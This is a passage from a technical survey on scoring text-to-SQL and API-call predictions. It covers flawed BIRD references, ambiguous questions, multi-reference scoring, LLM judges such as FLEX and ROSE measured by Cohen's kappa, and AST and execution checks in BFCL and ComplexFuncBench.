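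Zhou and colleagues approached the ranking problem by calculation. They assumed 564 flawed questions out of 1,534. Correcting one question can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions' worth, if one system gains the point and the other loses it. If those changes go in random directions, the standard deviation of the gap is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1534} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

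We can be 95% confident that one system is better than another only if their scores differ by at least 5.09 points (1.645 standard errors). By this measure, the top system on BIRD's development set can't be shown to be better than any of the next 20.

Zhou and colleagues consider this estimate conservative because similar systems tend to gain and lose points on the same questions. But the formula also assumes that the errors don't favour either system. The missing `DISTINCT` helped the system that shared the annotators' habits and hurt the other, and errors of that kind add up instead of cancelling. Even a gap of more than five points between a fine-tuned system and a prompted one could be misleading.

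### How often a second reading changes the answer

To measure the effect of ambiguity, Xu and colleagues identified 664 questions in BIRD's development set whose wording leaves a calculation choice open, such as whether to return all tied rows or whether to count rows or distinct items. For each question, they edited the reference query to follow the other reading and ran both versions. The answer changed for 156 questions, one in ten of the whole development set.

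| BIRD question | Reference | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the tallest superhero? | 1 hero | 2 tied heroes |
| How many of the banned cards are white border? | 258 rows | 89 cards |
| Of the patients diagnosed with SJS, how many have a normal total protein level? | 780 lab records | 37 patients |

They then gave 137 such questions to four recent models (GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic). Two of the researchers judged the other reading valid for 79 of the questions. On those, the models scored 25% against BIRD's references and 57% when either reading counted as correct. On all three questions in the table, every model answered according to the other reading, and BIRD's scorer marked all of the answers wrong.

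The jump from 25% to 57% applies only to questions chosen because the choice matters. It amounts to 99 answers across four models, or about 25 per model, which is 1.6 points on the full development set. The true effect of ambiguity is larger, because this test leaves out the most familiar kind, where a word in the question could refer to several columns. For example, a query for "schools in Riverside" returns 6 rows if it filters by district, 60 by county and 7 by city.

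The references don't follow one convention either. When a question asks for an extreme value, the reference queries written by BIRD's and Spider's own annotators return a single row more than 90% of the time. Among the questions that Spider imported from two older datasets, Geo and Restaurants, only 21 of 247 reference queries do. A model that always returns one row would be marked mostly right on one part of Spider and mostly wrong on another, for questions with the same wording.

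### Accepting several references

If a question has several right answers, a scorer can store a reference for each and accept a prediction that matches any of them. With references $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ for one question, the score is the maximum over the individual comparisons:

$$\text{score}(\hat{Q}) = \max_{j} \; \mathbb{I}\big(f(\hat{Q}, D) = f(Q_j, D)\big)$$

For the bookshop with five books, the question "What is the average price of our titles?" has two right answers. The average is 10.20 over all five rows, or 10.75 if the two editions of *Harbour* count as one title. The toolkit by Hassanzadeh and colleagues runs every reference and keeps the highest score, so a prediction that returns 10.75 scores 0 against the first reference, 1 against the second, and 1 overall. Besides ambiguity, they mention swapped rows and columns, and small rounding differences between operators.

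Under this rule, a prediction that picks one reading without telling the user scores the same as one that gives both answers and explains the difference. Xu and colleagues looked at ambiguous questions for which a model could compute both readings when asked for each separately. Given the ambiguous wording, models returned both in only 15% to 58% of cases, depending on the model.

### What a list of references costs

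Hu and colleagues collected several reference queries for each question. They had GPT-4.1 propose 180 questions for each of six databases and kept those that were both realistic and ambiguous. They marked the ambiguous phrases in each question, listed the valid readings of each phrase, and wrote a query for every combination of readings. They then repeated the annotation with finished guidelines and checked it once more. This produced 413 queries for 101 questions and took an average of 2.5 hours of work per question. At that rate, annotating BIRD's development set would take about 3,800 hours, although ordinary questions should go faster than ones chosen for their ambiguity.

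The number of reference queries multiplies with each ambiguous phrase, so a question with three such phrases and two readings of each needs eight. Some phrases have too many possible readings to list. A "high transaction amount" could start at any threshold, so Hu and colleagues store a query with a variable in place of the number, and a simulated user supplies the value when the model asks.

They kept the work manageable by giving the model written conventions on matters like ties and rounding, so the benchmark doesn't need separate references for them. This seems the best way to handle ties, because it removes the choice from the question with almost no downside. Jin and Zhu instead rewrite the question until only one reading remains. This also produces a clean score, but the model no longer faces the kind of question that real users ask.

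Other lists, like Spider 2.0's, grow from the answers that teams submit. This takes less work than writing every query in advance, but a new kind of correct answer fails until a maintainer notices it, and systems that have already submitted have an advantage over newcomers.

### When the list is too loose

Each added reference also makes the scorer accept any wrong query that happens to return the same result. Suppose someone adds a third reference that reads the bookshop question as asking for the average over books with a known author, which is 9.00. If a model's query joins `book` to `author` unnecessarily, it drops *Atlas* and also returns 9.00. The scorer would have rejected this query under the first two references, but now marks it correct.

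Hu and colleagues also deliberately loosen the scoring by allowing extra columns, so a table with both gross and net revenue counts as correct whichever one the user meant. But this rule makes it easier for a `SELECT *` query to pass.

References taken from accepted answers can also let wrong answers through, as *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work* (2026) illustrates. The study used a 450-task benchmark whose references are secret. The researchers rebuilt them by taking the most common answer among submissions that the official grader had accepted, with a threshold of 75% agreement. They checked these consensus answers by hand and found five wrong, which left references for 401 tasks. When the official grader later scored their systems' answers, it agreed with their verdicts on 382 of the 401 tasks. In the other 19, the rebuilt references had let a wrong answer through.

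### Generated and human SQL on open-ended questions

Employees' questions about company data are often vaguer than those in BIRD. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026) tested their system on BEAVER, a benchmark of enterprise databases. They used a language model to divide its 209 questions into 114 with essentially one correct query and 95 open-ended ones, such as requests for "top performing" products without saying how many or by what measure. A language model then compared the generated query with the human-written reference, without being told which was which, and separately scored each query from 0 to 10.

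| | One correct query (114) | Open-ended (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, human SQL | 8.50 | 8.85 |
| Average score, generated SQL | 7.55 | 9.00 |
| Human SQL preferred | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| Generated SQL preferred | 26.3% | 28.4% |
| Both adequate | 3.5% | 7.4% |

In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the human query more than twice as often as the generated one. This doesn't support the conclusion that Akgül and colleagues draw from the scores, that generated SQL matches or exceeds the human standard on open-ended questions. The scoring instructions tell the judge to reward any reasonable interpretation, so both kinds of query score close to the maximum, where a difference of 0.15 means little. The judge also preferred the human query almost as often on open-ended questions as on the others. One would expect a weaker preference on open-ended questions if their references were just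 one arbitrary choice among many.

No person took part in this comparison. Akgül and colleagues did check their judge against two data engineers, and it agreed with them in 83% of the cases where the engineers had a clear preference. But that check used a different set of 35 questions and compared two generated queries, not a generated query with a human one. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that a query can differ from the reference and still be useful. One question asks about rooms for subjects that computer science students can enrol in. The generated query used the subjects their department offers, while the reference used the requirements for the major. The judge gave the generated query 8 out of 10, but a scorer that compared its result with the reference's would have given it 0.

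## Learned models and language models as judges of SQL

Akgül and colleagues asked a general language model for a verdict, and researchers have also trained small networks to measure how similar two queries are. Neither approach provides a proof, so the evidence for each is mostly how often it agrees with human experts.

### A trained similarity score

Zhan, Cui and colleagues presented FuncEvalGMN in 2025, in *Towards Database-Free Text-to-SQL Evaluation*. It compares the prediction with the reference and needs no test data:

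1. Turn each query into a tree of relational operators, the steps a database takes to answer it, such as reading a table, filtering rows or joining. Many differently worded queries already become alike here.
2. Give each node of the tree a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the operator and the columns and constants it uses.
3. Pass both trees through a graph matching network. In each round, every node updates its vector using its neighbours in its own tree and the nodes it most resembles in the other tree.
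4. Combine the node vectors into one vector per query, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and accept the prediction if they are close enough, $\lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert < \tau$, where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold.

Training on labelled pairs moves equivalent queries closer together and pushes the others apart. The difficulty is that a small edit can matter more than a large one. Here are a reference, a wrong prediction and a correct one:

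```sql
SELECT title FROM book WHERE saleprice < 10
SELECT title FROM book WHERE saleprice < 11
SELECT title FROM book WHERE id IN
  (SELECT id FROM book WHERE saleprice < 10)
```

The wrong prediction has the same tree as the reference except for one number. The correct prediction reads the table twice and combines the results, so its tree has a different shape. If the network puts the wrong query at a distance of 0.1 from the reference and the correct one at 0.3, no threshold accepts the correct query and rejects the wrong one. Training can make the network more sensitive to constants, but a changed constant isn't always an error. If prices are whole numbers, `saleprice <= 9` differs from the reference in both its operator and its constant but always returns the same books.

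Pei and colleagues group FuncEvalGMN with ETM, the tree comparison described earlier, because both measure closeness to a reference rather than whether the query answers the question. Graph matching is still attractive for training models because it takes little compute per query. Weng, Wu and colleagues use it as a training reward in *Graph-Reward-SQL* because running every query is slow and scoring queries with a language model takes a lot of GPU memory.

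### Two prompts for comparing queries

In *LLM-SQL-Solver*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could decide if two queries are equivalent. They wrote one prompt for strict equivalence and another for a looser standard. Both prompts include the two queries and the schema with its keys, but not the user's question.

The strict prompt, Miniature & Mull, tells the model to invent a small database and work out what each query returns on it. If the results are the same, the model changes the data and looks for a difference. For the conditions `saleprice < 10` and `saleprice <= 10`, it might start with books priced at 8 and 15, find that both queries return only the book at 8, then change 15 to 10 and find that only the second query returns that book. This is the search from the section on counterexample databases, except that the model does it entirely in text, with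 no database engine to catch a mistake.

Explain & Compare prompts the model to explain what each query is for and then decide whether the differences are significant. The standard is pragmatic equivalence, meaning both results give the user the same practical information even if the format or details differ. Zhao and colleagues apply this standard generously. In one example, they treat a query for players' country of birth as equivalent to a query for their city of birth. They also accept a pair from a well-known database bug, in which both queries look for parts whose stock equals their number of shipments, but one query loses every part with no shipments. They argue that even experts missed the difference. But it can still matter, because a manager looking for parts with no stock and no shipments would get an empty list from that query.

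The prompts spell out the steps because models otherwise tended to call queries equivalent when they only looked alike. *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?* (2024) found the same bias in models from Code Llama-7B to GPT-4. Nearly all of them did well on equivalent pairs but badly on non-equivalent ones, which included students' answers with small mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues concluded from 70 Spider pairs, each labelled by at least three experts, that their method matched human preferences better than execution accuracy did. Two later studies with larger samples found the opposite. Both measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

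### Cohen's kappa

The scorer in the first section judged 77 of 100 predictions correctly. That sounds decent until one notices that 70 of the predictions were right, so a scorer that marked everything correct would have managed 70. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the scorer assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. The scorer marked 53% correct and 70% were actually correct, so a random verdict of "correct" would be given and be right in 0.53 × 0.70 = 37.1% of cases.

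| | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer and truth both "correct" | 50 | 37.1 |
| Scorer and truth both "wrong" | 27 | 14.1 |
| Total agreement | 77 | 51.2 |

Kappa is therefore (0.77 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.53, which most text-to-SQL papers would write as 53%. Perfect agreement gives 100%, and the scorer that marks everything correct gets 0. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong predictions in the sample, so values from two different samples aren't directly comparable.

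### FLEX

*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) gives the judge much more information, namely the question, the schema, the benchmark's hints, the reference and the prediction. It runs both queries first and chooses the judge's instructions according to the outcome.

If the results match, the judge checks whether the query is wrong and matched only by chance. It examines the choice of tables and columns, the filters, the treatment of `NULL`, cases with several matching rows, and unnecessary clauses such as `DISTINCT`. It doesn't see the results, because seeing identical results made it accept queries too readily. If the results differ, the judge does see them, and it checks whether the query is correct anyway. The results might differ only in layout or number format, the question might have several valid answers, or the reference might be wrong.

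Kim and colleagues took 200 BIRD predictions from two systems, 100 whose results matched the reference's and 100 whose results didn't. Three SQL experts judged them and settled disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o was the judge for FLEX and LLM-SQL-Solver. Prometheus-2 is an open model trained as a general-purpose judge.

| Scorer | Kappa | Agreement when results match | Agreement when results differ |
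|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 62.00 | 79% | 83% |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | 52.29 | 70% | 83% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 61.14 | 78% | 83% |
| FLEX | 87.04 | 88% | 99% |
| FLEX without the question | 80.10 | 84% | 96% |
| FLEX without the reference | 29.36 | 72% | 56% |

Execution accuracy accepted 21 wrong predictions and rejected 17 right ones. FLEX made 13 errors, 12 of them on predictions whose results matched those of the reference query.

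The bottom two rows show that removing the user's question lowered FLEX's kappa by 7 points, while removing the reference lowered it by 58. With GPT-4o, FLEX mostly compares queries with the reference, allowing for harmless differences and sometimes detecting that the reference is faulty.

Kim and colleagues then used FLEX to rescore 50 published systems. The average score rose by 2.6 points on both Spider and BIRD, and some systems moved up to eight places in the Spider ranking and five in the BIRD ranking. SuperSQL gained 6.7 points on BIRD, while one fine-tuned CodeS model lost 1.3.

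### Equivalence checks on business queries

Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 77 pairs of queries from Dataverse, Microsoft's platform for business data. Their program first tidies both queries and tries string and clause matching, which accepted 31 of the 56 equivalent pairs and none of the 21 non-equivalent ones. Only the remaining pairs need a language model. Because its verdicts can change between runs, they ask it three times. If the answers disagree, they can ask five times and take the majority.

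GPT-4 was right 95% of the time when it called two queries equivalent, but only 64% of the time when it called them different. These percentages are consistent with a count of only 58 of the 77 pairs, 11 of them not equivalent, so they are weak evidence of how many wrong queries the judge lets through. Zeng and colleagues later reached 100% on the same data, but by then they had revised the program several times.

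A larger test used 160 artificial pairs, half of them equivalent, that covered constructs such as joins, subqueries and aggregation. With GPT-4o, the first version recognised 61% of the equivalent pairs and 90% of the non-equivalent ones. Many failures involved a subquery in one query and a join in the other, so Zeng and colleagues added a step that rewrites subqueries as left joins, together with the Miniature & Mull prompt. The new version recognised 95% of the equivalent pairs but only 84% of the non-equivalent ones, which meant 27 fewer false negatives and 5 more false positives. Rewriting subqueries as joins can hide a real difference, since the two aren't always interchangeable.

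### ROSE: a prover and a refuter

FLEX shows the judge the reference from the start, and the judge leans on it. ROSE, the metric by Pei and colleagues, holds the reference back until the judge has already formed an opinion:

1. Run the prediction. If it fails, the score is 0.
2. Compare its result with the reference's. If they differ, a language model called the prover receives the question, the hints, the schema, the prediction and its result, but *not* the reference. It writes down what the answer should contain and what the query does, and decides whether the query answers the question. If it decides against the query, the score is 0.
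3. A second call, the refuter, sees both queries, both results and the prover's reasoning. Its instructions describe the reference as a noisy source that may itself be wrong. It can overturn the prover's approval only for a clear error, such as a missing requirement or the wrong column.
4. If the results matched in step 2, skip the prover and send the two queries straight to the refuter, without results, to look for luck.

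The prediction scores 1 if nothing has rejected it. The refuter also reports whether the question is ambiguous and whether the reference is faulty.

One example in the instructions is the question "Which product is the top seller this quarter?" Suppose the reference adds up units sold, the prediction adds up revenue, and the two return different products. Execution accuracy marks the prediction wrong. Under ROSE, the prover should accept it, because "top seller" can mean either. The refuter then finds that the reference counts units, but it is instructed not to object to other reasonable readings, so it should label the question ambiguous and let the approval stand. If the prediction had not filtered by quarter, the prover should have rejected it.

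A real BIRD query takes the other route. The question asks how many accounts have running contracts in branch location 1, and the prediction amounts to

```sql
SELECT COUNT(a.account_id)
FROM account a JOIN loan l ON a.account_id = l.account_id
WHERE a.district_id = 1 AND l.status IN ('C', 'D')
```

This query returns the same number as the reference, so it skips the prover. The refuter compares the two queries and flags that this one counts loans instead of accounts, so an account with two running loans would count twice. It rejects the query, which scores 0. The human experts had marked the query correct because the count is right on the existing data. Whether the refuter or the experts are right depends on how the query is used. It works for a one-time count, but a monthly report would be wrong as soon as an account had two running loans.

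On the BIRD pairs, ROSE's verdict differed from the experts' in 29 cases. Fifteen were of this kind, and another 11 concerned units and formats, such as a query that returns a proportion when the question asks for a percentage. ROSE was stricter than the experts in 26 of the 29.

### Agreement on 585 labelled pairs

Pei and colleagues tested all these scorers on 585 predictions from Spider and BIRD. The experts judged 426 of them correct and 159 wrong. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

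| Scorer | Correct predictions rejected (of 426) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 159) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETM | 377 | 0 | 6.60% |
| LLM-SQL-Solver with o3 | 339 | 0 | 12.24% |
| Execution accuracy | 255 | 3 | 25.56% |
| FLEX with o3 | 119 | 4 | 56.70% |
| Prover alone, with o3 | 26 | 59 | 60.74% |
| ROSE with o3 | 39 | 9 | 80.43% |

The prover alone rejects few correct predictions, but it accepts 37% of the wrong ones. Adding the refuter cuts false positives from 59 to 9 and raises false negatives only from 26 to 39. References with many errors are evidently still useful if the judge doesn't have to match them.

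Both competing LLM-based methods err mostly by rejecting correct predictions. With o3, LLM-SQL-Solver no longer showed the earlier bias towards judging queries equivalent. It accepted no wrong predictions but rejected four out of five correct ones.

The choice of judge model matters about as much as the design:

| Judge model | FLEX | Prover alone | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 56.70% | 60.74% | 80.43% |
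| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.53% | 48.28% | 69.68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.09% | 46.90% | 64.49% |

ROSE performs best with every judge, but ROSE with DeepSeek-R1 is only about 4 points better than the prover alone with o3. On the BIRD pairs, three other open models reached between 57% and 65%, compared with 81% for o3. The refuter's labels are also less accurate with weaker judges. Manual checks confirmed 84% of the references o3 labeled faulty, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-R1.

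### Why ETM does so badly here

ETM had almost no errors in Ascoli and colleagues' study, but here it rejects 377 of the 426 correct predictions. The main reason is that Ascoli and colleagues required equivalence to the reference, while Pei and colleagues' experts judged whether a prediction answered the question. Of those 426 predictions, 255 returned a different result from the reference. Except where ties or similar accidents caused the difference, these can't be equivalent to the reference, so ETM was right to reject them under the equivalence standard.

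The remaining 122 rejections had matching results and are harder to explain. ETM accepted only 49 of the 171 correct predictions that passed on execution, or 29%. In Ascoli and colleagues' results on BIRD, it accepted about two thirds of the predictions that passed. Some of the 122 presumably matched by luck on one database, and others may be equivalent queries that ETM's rules don't cover. The sample may also contain unusually few predictions written like the reference.

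### How far to trust the experts

The 585 pairs aren't typical of what text-to-SQL systems produce. On the Spider part, execution accepted only about one prediction in five, although the systems include SuperSQL, which passes on more than four in five of Spider's development questions. Execution accuracy looks worse on a sample with so many mismatches than it would on a whole benchmark, so the metric's kappa of 25.56% applies to this sample, not to Spider or BIRD in general.

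Two of five experts labelled each pair, and Pei and colleagues kept only the pairs on which both agreed. They acknowledge that this favours clear cases and drops some of the ambiguous ones, which are the hardest to judge. Agreement with ROSE on all predictions would probably be lower. Human experts don't always agree with one another either. Before their discussion, the three experts in the FLEX study had a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement for more than two raters) of 79.32.

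The labelling screen may also have pushed the experts towards accepting. It showed the reference next to the prediction and indicated whether the results matched. An expert who clicked "No" had to write a comment, but one who clicked "Yes" didn't. On BIRD, the experts then accepted 121 of the 124 predictions whose results matched. The experts in the FLEX study, also working on BIRD, accepted only 79 of 100. They differed even more on predictions with mismatching results:

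| Expert panel, BIRD predictions | Accepted when results matched | Accepted when results differed |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX study | 79% | 17% |
| ROSE study | 98% | 48% |

The panels would not have agreed exactly, because the predictions came from partly different systems and the consensus rule removed some cases in the ROSE study. But a gap between 17% and 48% suggests that they also had different ideas of an acceptable answer. This helps explain why FLEX had a kappa of 87.04 with its own experts when GPT-4o was the judge, but was too strict for the ROSE panel and had a kappa of only 55.20 on that study's BIRD pairs, even with the newer o3 as judge.

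ROSE's instructions also settle questions that people disagree about. They allow both `LIMIT 1` and a `MAX` subquery when a question doesn't mention ties, so for the cheapest-book question ROSE would accept the query that returns only one of two tied books. They also count 2010 as part of "after 2010", which many users would dispute. A team with other conventions would have to rewrite the instructions and check the judge again.

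### GPT-5 at 56% or 89%

Pei and colleagues used o3 as a judge to rescore 19 systems on BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset of BIRD. Jin and Zhu later found errors in more than half of the subset's examples.

| System | Type | Execution accuracy | ROSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | general model | 55.74% | 88.93% | +33.2 |
| GPT-4 | general model | 48.98% | 66.53% | +17.6 |
| OmniSQL-32B | fine-tuned | 68.92% | 79.49% | +10.6 |
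| CSC-SQL-32B | fine-tuned | 71.52% | 78.27% | +6.8 |
| CodeS-15B | fine-tuned | 50.77% | 49.01% | −1.8 |
| RESDSQL-3B | fine-tuned | 35.87% | 34.57% | −1.3 |

GPT-5 scores 16 points below CSC-SQL-32B by execution but nearly 11 points above it by ROSE. The older fine-tuned systems score slightly lower under ROSE, which means that their lucky matches outnumbered the correct queries that execution had wrongly rejected. Like Ascoli and colleagues, Pei and colleagues point to the annotators' style, which fine-tuned models learn. OmniSQL was trained mainly on synthetic data and has a larger gap, which fits this account.

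GPT-5's gain is plausible given the state of the references, but its size is less certain. On the BIRD pairs with expert labels, ROSE rejected 26 of 216 correct predictions, so a system that made no mistakes should score about 88%. GPT-5 scored 88.93%. ROSE's error rates probably don't carry over to GPT-5, because if they did, the score would mean that GPT-5 answered all 500 questions correctly, which is hard to believe on questions this ambiguous. The labelled pairs include no GPT-5 predictions, and ROSE may accept wrong queries from GPT-5 more often than from the older systems. Both o3 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI, so they might also misread the same questions in the same way.

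The scores by difficulty also call for some caution. GPT-5 gets 91.10% on BIRD's simple questions and 89.90% on its hardest ones, but its execution scores for those groups differ by 23 points. Kim and colleagues found that, for older systems on the hardest questions, execution scoring accepted more wrong queries than it rejected right ones, so FLEX lowered those scores. New expert labels for GPT-5's answers would show how much of the difference is real.

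### Cost and changing judges

FLEX with GPT-4o judged BIRD's 1,534 development questions in under 20 minutes for about $6, while human volunteers needed two hours for 200 questions. With o3, ROSE costs $0.0070 per prediction and FLEX costs $0.0118, because ROSE has shorter prompts and needs only one call for 55% of predictions. These costs are low for a leaderboard but not for training, where a million ROSE verdicts would cost about $7,000. ROSE also takes 22 seconds per prediction, compared with about one second for execution, although running eight predictions at a time cuts the average to 3.35 seconds.

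A language model's scores also depend on the model, which the provider can change or withdraw, and scores from different judges aren't comparable. Pei and colleagues therefore put the judge's name and release month in the metric's name, as in ROSE with o3 from April 2025. They will adopt a new judge only if it beats the current one on all four of their measures, including kappa and accuracy, across the 585 pairs, and they keep old scores under the old label.

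This makes it clear which judge produced a score, but it means checking every future judge against labels on predictions from 2025 or earlier. The systems under test keep improving, and o3 was already older than GPT-5 when it judged GPT-5's queries. A new judge could pass the check on the 585 pairs and still miss mistakes that only newer models make.

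## Scoring a single API call

An API call can vary less than a SQL query. It names one function and gives a value for each parameter, so there are no joins or subqueries to rearrange. Correct calls still differ from the reference, mostly in how the values are written.

Suppose the bookshop is planning a reading, and its assistant has a tool called `request_quotes`, which asks nearby halls for a price:

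| Parameter | Type | Required | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `city` | string | yes | where to look |
| `max_miles` | float | yes | distance from the centre |
| `message` | string | yes | note to the hall's owner |
| `currency` | string | no, default `"USD"` | currency of the quote |

The user wants quotes in dollars for halls in New York within 5 miles of the centre, and asks the assistant to mention that they need a microphone. The reference is

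```python
request_quotes(city="New York", max_miles=5, currency="USD",
               message="We need a microphone.")
```

Five predictions each differ from the reference call in one way, and all five satisfy the user if the service recognises both spellings of the city. An AST scorer splits the call into a function name and named arguments, then compares the parts.

| Change in the prediction | String match | AST match, one value per parameter | AST match with lists of accepted values |
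|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in another order | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `currency` left out | rejects | rejects | accepts if the annotator allowed it |
| `city="New York, NY"` | rejects | rejects | accepts if it is on the list |
| `max_miles=5.0` | rejects | accepts if it compares numbers by value | accepts on the same condition |
| `message="Please provide a microphone."` | rejects | rejects | accepts only if the annotator thought of this wording |

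Whether `5.0` counts as correct also depends on the parameter's declared type. If the parameter were a number of guests, declared as an integer, a type check would reject `5.0`, and so would some real services.

### The leaderboard's AST check

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) uses lists of accepted values. Patil and colleagues inspect the structure of calls because this method scales to thousands of functions, which would be hard to run for every test.

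One entry in *bfcl v3*, a copy of the leaderboard's data on Hugging Face, has a tool that compares the popularity of code repositories over time. The parameter `repos` is a string of repository names separated by commas. The optional parameter `aligned` starts all the histories from the same point, and its default is false. The stored answer is

```json
{"github_star": {"repos": ["ShishirPatil/gorilla,gorilla-llm/gorilla-cli"],
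                 "aligned": [true]}}
```

The square brackets hold the accepted values, here one for each parameter. Going by the descriptions in *APIGen* (2024) and *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), the check works like this:

1. Parse the output into a function name and arguments.
2. Compare the function name with the reference.
3. Check the parameters against the tool definition. Every required one has to be there.
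4. Check the type of each value. The elements of a list have to come in the reference's order.
5. Look up each value in its list of accepted values. An optional parameter can be missing only if the annotator allowed for that, because the checker doesn't read defaults from the tool definition.

A call that leaves out `aligned` correctly fails, because the tool would use the default and draw a different chart. But a call that names the same two repositories in the opposite order also fails, because the checker compares `repos` as a single string and the annotator listed only one order.

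If a request needs several calls, all of them must pass. BFCL's category names can mislead here. A "Multiple" question offers the model several tools but needs only one call, while a "Parallel" question needs several calls (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, 2026). Another category tests whether the model avoids calling a tool when none fits. The scorer only checks that there is no call, so a model that rarely responds can do well by accident, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out.

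### What lists of accepted values can't express

Listing values takes much less work than listing whole references. If the annotator of the hall request writes down three spellings of the city, two options for the currency (USD or nothing) and four wordings of the message, those nine entries cover 24 calls. In SQL, the annotator would have to write most of those variants as separate queries.

Listing acceptable values for each parameter separately keeps the annotation short, but it fails when the correct value of one parameter depends on another. In the dice example from the first section, `k=5, p=0.6` and `k=15, p=0.4` are both correct. To accept both calls, an annotator would have to list 5 and 15 for `k`, and 0.6 and 0.4 for `p`. The scorer would then also accept `k=5, p=0.4` and `k=15, p=0.6`, which both return about 0.075 instead of 0.0013. No pair of separate lists can accept the two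 correct calls without also accepting the two wrong ones.

Free text is a more common problem, since no list of accepted answers can include every way to ask for a microphone. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) puts a placeholder in fields without a single right answer. The wording then no longer affects the score, but a message asking for a piano scores the same as one asking for a microphone.

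*CONFETTI* (2025) marks names, numbers and other non-string values as right or wrong and scores strings with AlignScore, a trained model that measures how well two texts agree. This allows partial credit for any string, which makes sense for a message but less sense for a ticker symbol or booking code, where one wrong letter makes the call useless.

*PluginEval* (2026) uses an LLM judge that sees the user's request, the predicted calls and the human-verified reference. The judge can use the request only to decide whether two values mean the same thing, and it can't add requirements or overrule the reference. This is nearly the opposite of ROSE, whose judge treats the reference as possibly wrong. PluginEval's rule should make verdicts more consistent, but a correct call will fail whenever the reference is wrong or lists only one of several valid values.

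### Running the call instead

BFCL also has categories in which the scorer runs the function, including the one that contains the dice question. Inspect Evals shows that the question's entry requires an exact match on the execution result. The scorer runs the reference and the prediction and compares the numbers, so `k=15, p=0.4` should pass. It could still fail because the computer multiplies the same factors in a different order, which can change the last digit, but a small tolerance would prevent this.

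Running calls to outside services is less reliable, because a correct call can fail when the service is unavailable or limits the number of calls. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists categories that need keys for external APIs. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), on a function-calling model from IBM, describes the results on the REST category, which calls web services, as very brittle for these reasons.

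The same paper reports that IBM's model scored 84.11% on BFCL's AST categories and 86.50% on the executed ones. Because the two scores come from different questions, their closeness doesn't show how often the two checks would give the same result for the same call. Measuring that requires scoring one set of outputs both ways.

API-Bank, a 2023 benchmark in which most tasks need one call, includes its own implementations of the tools, so it doesn't depend on outside services. According to *RubricRefine* (2026), the scorer parses the prediction, checks the API's name, runs the call, and applies a check written for that API. One task asks for (5 + 6) × 3, and the reference passes the formula `(5+6)*3` to a calculator. Comparing arguments would reject `3*(5+6)`, while checking the result would accept it because both formulas return 33. Checking the result would also accept the formula `33` from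 a model that had done the calculation itself, so it can't show that the model used the tool as intended.

An API call can run without an error and still be wrong. If a user asks for halls in New York, a request for halls in Newark will also run. *RAG Strategies for Natural Language-Based SQL Query and REST API Call Generation* (2026) reports how many generated calls succeed on a mock server, but notes that success doesn't establish that a call is correct.

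### Three chances to match: ComplexFuncBench

Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ComplexFuncBench*, combine several of these methods. (Lucen Zhong's team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University wrote neither of the SQL papers by a Zhong discussed earlier.) Their benchmark has 1,000 travel requests that use 43 functions from Booking.com. A model may make several calls at once, so the scorer first has to work out which reference each prediction should match:

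1. Check the format. The function has to exist, and the required parameters have to be present and have the right types. If not, the model gets an error message and can try again.
2. Turn each call, name and parameters together, into a vector with a text-embedding model, and calculate the similarity of every prediction to every reference.
3. Pair them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This is the assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it.
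4. Accept a prediction if it is identical to its partner, if both calls return the same API response, or if GPT-4o judges them equivalent. Any one of the three is enough.

An accepted call receives the response that the annotators stored for the reference, and a rejected call receives a fixed error message.

Pairing by total similarity has a flaw. Suppose prediction 1 is identical to reference A:

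| | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Keeping the identical pair gives a total of 1.00 + 0.90 = 1.90, but swapping the partners gives 0.97 + 0.96 = 1.93. The algorithm therefore compares prediction 1 with the wrong reference and may reject a perfect call. This happens only with an unlucky set of similarity scores, and a scorer can avoid it by pairing identical calls before running the algorithm.

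Requiring identical text is the safest of the three matching rules because it accepts a wrong call only when the reference is wrong. On its own, though, it rejects most of the variants in the hall example.

Comparing responses accepts correct calls that omit default values. In Zhong and colleagues' example, a hotel search with `adults=1` and the same search without it return the same hotels because the default is 1. But as with running SQL on a single database, wrong calls can also match. Two searches for different dates match if both return an empty list, and a search that omits the filter for free wifi matches if every hotel in the results happens to have it. The problem is worse for tools that perform an action, because many return only a confirmation. If `request_quotes` always returns "request sent", a message asking for a piano matches one asking for a microphone. Comparing responses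 can also reject a correct call, for example when a live service changes its prices between the two requests.

The LLM can accept "NY" for "New York", which the other two rules might not. However, some of its instructions are too broad, which can cause mistakes. They treat a location with and without its country as the same, so "Sydney" and "Sydney, Canada" would be equivalent, even though one search for "Sydney" in the paper's examples returns airports in both Australia and Nova Scotia. The instructions also say that the order of parameters doesn't matter and give `add(1, 2)` and `add(2, 1)` as the example. That is right for addition, but `subtract(34, 4)` returns 30 and `subtract(4, 34)` returns −30.

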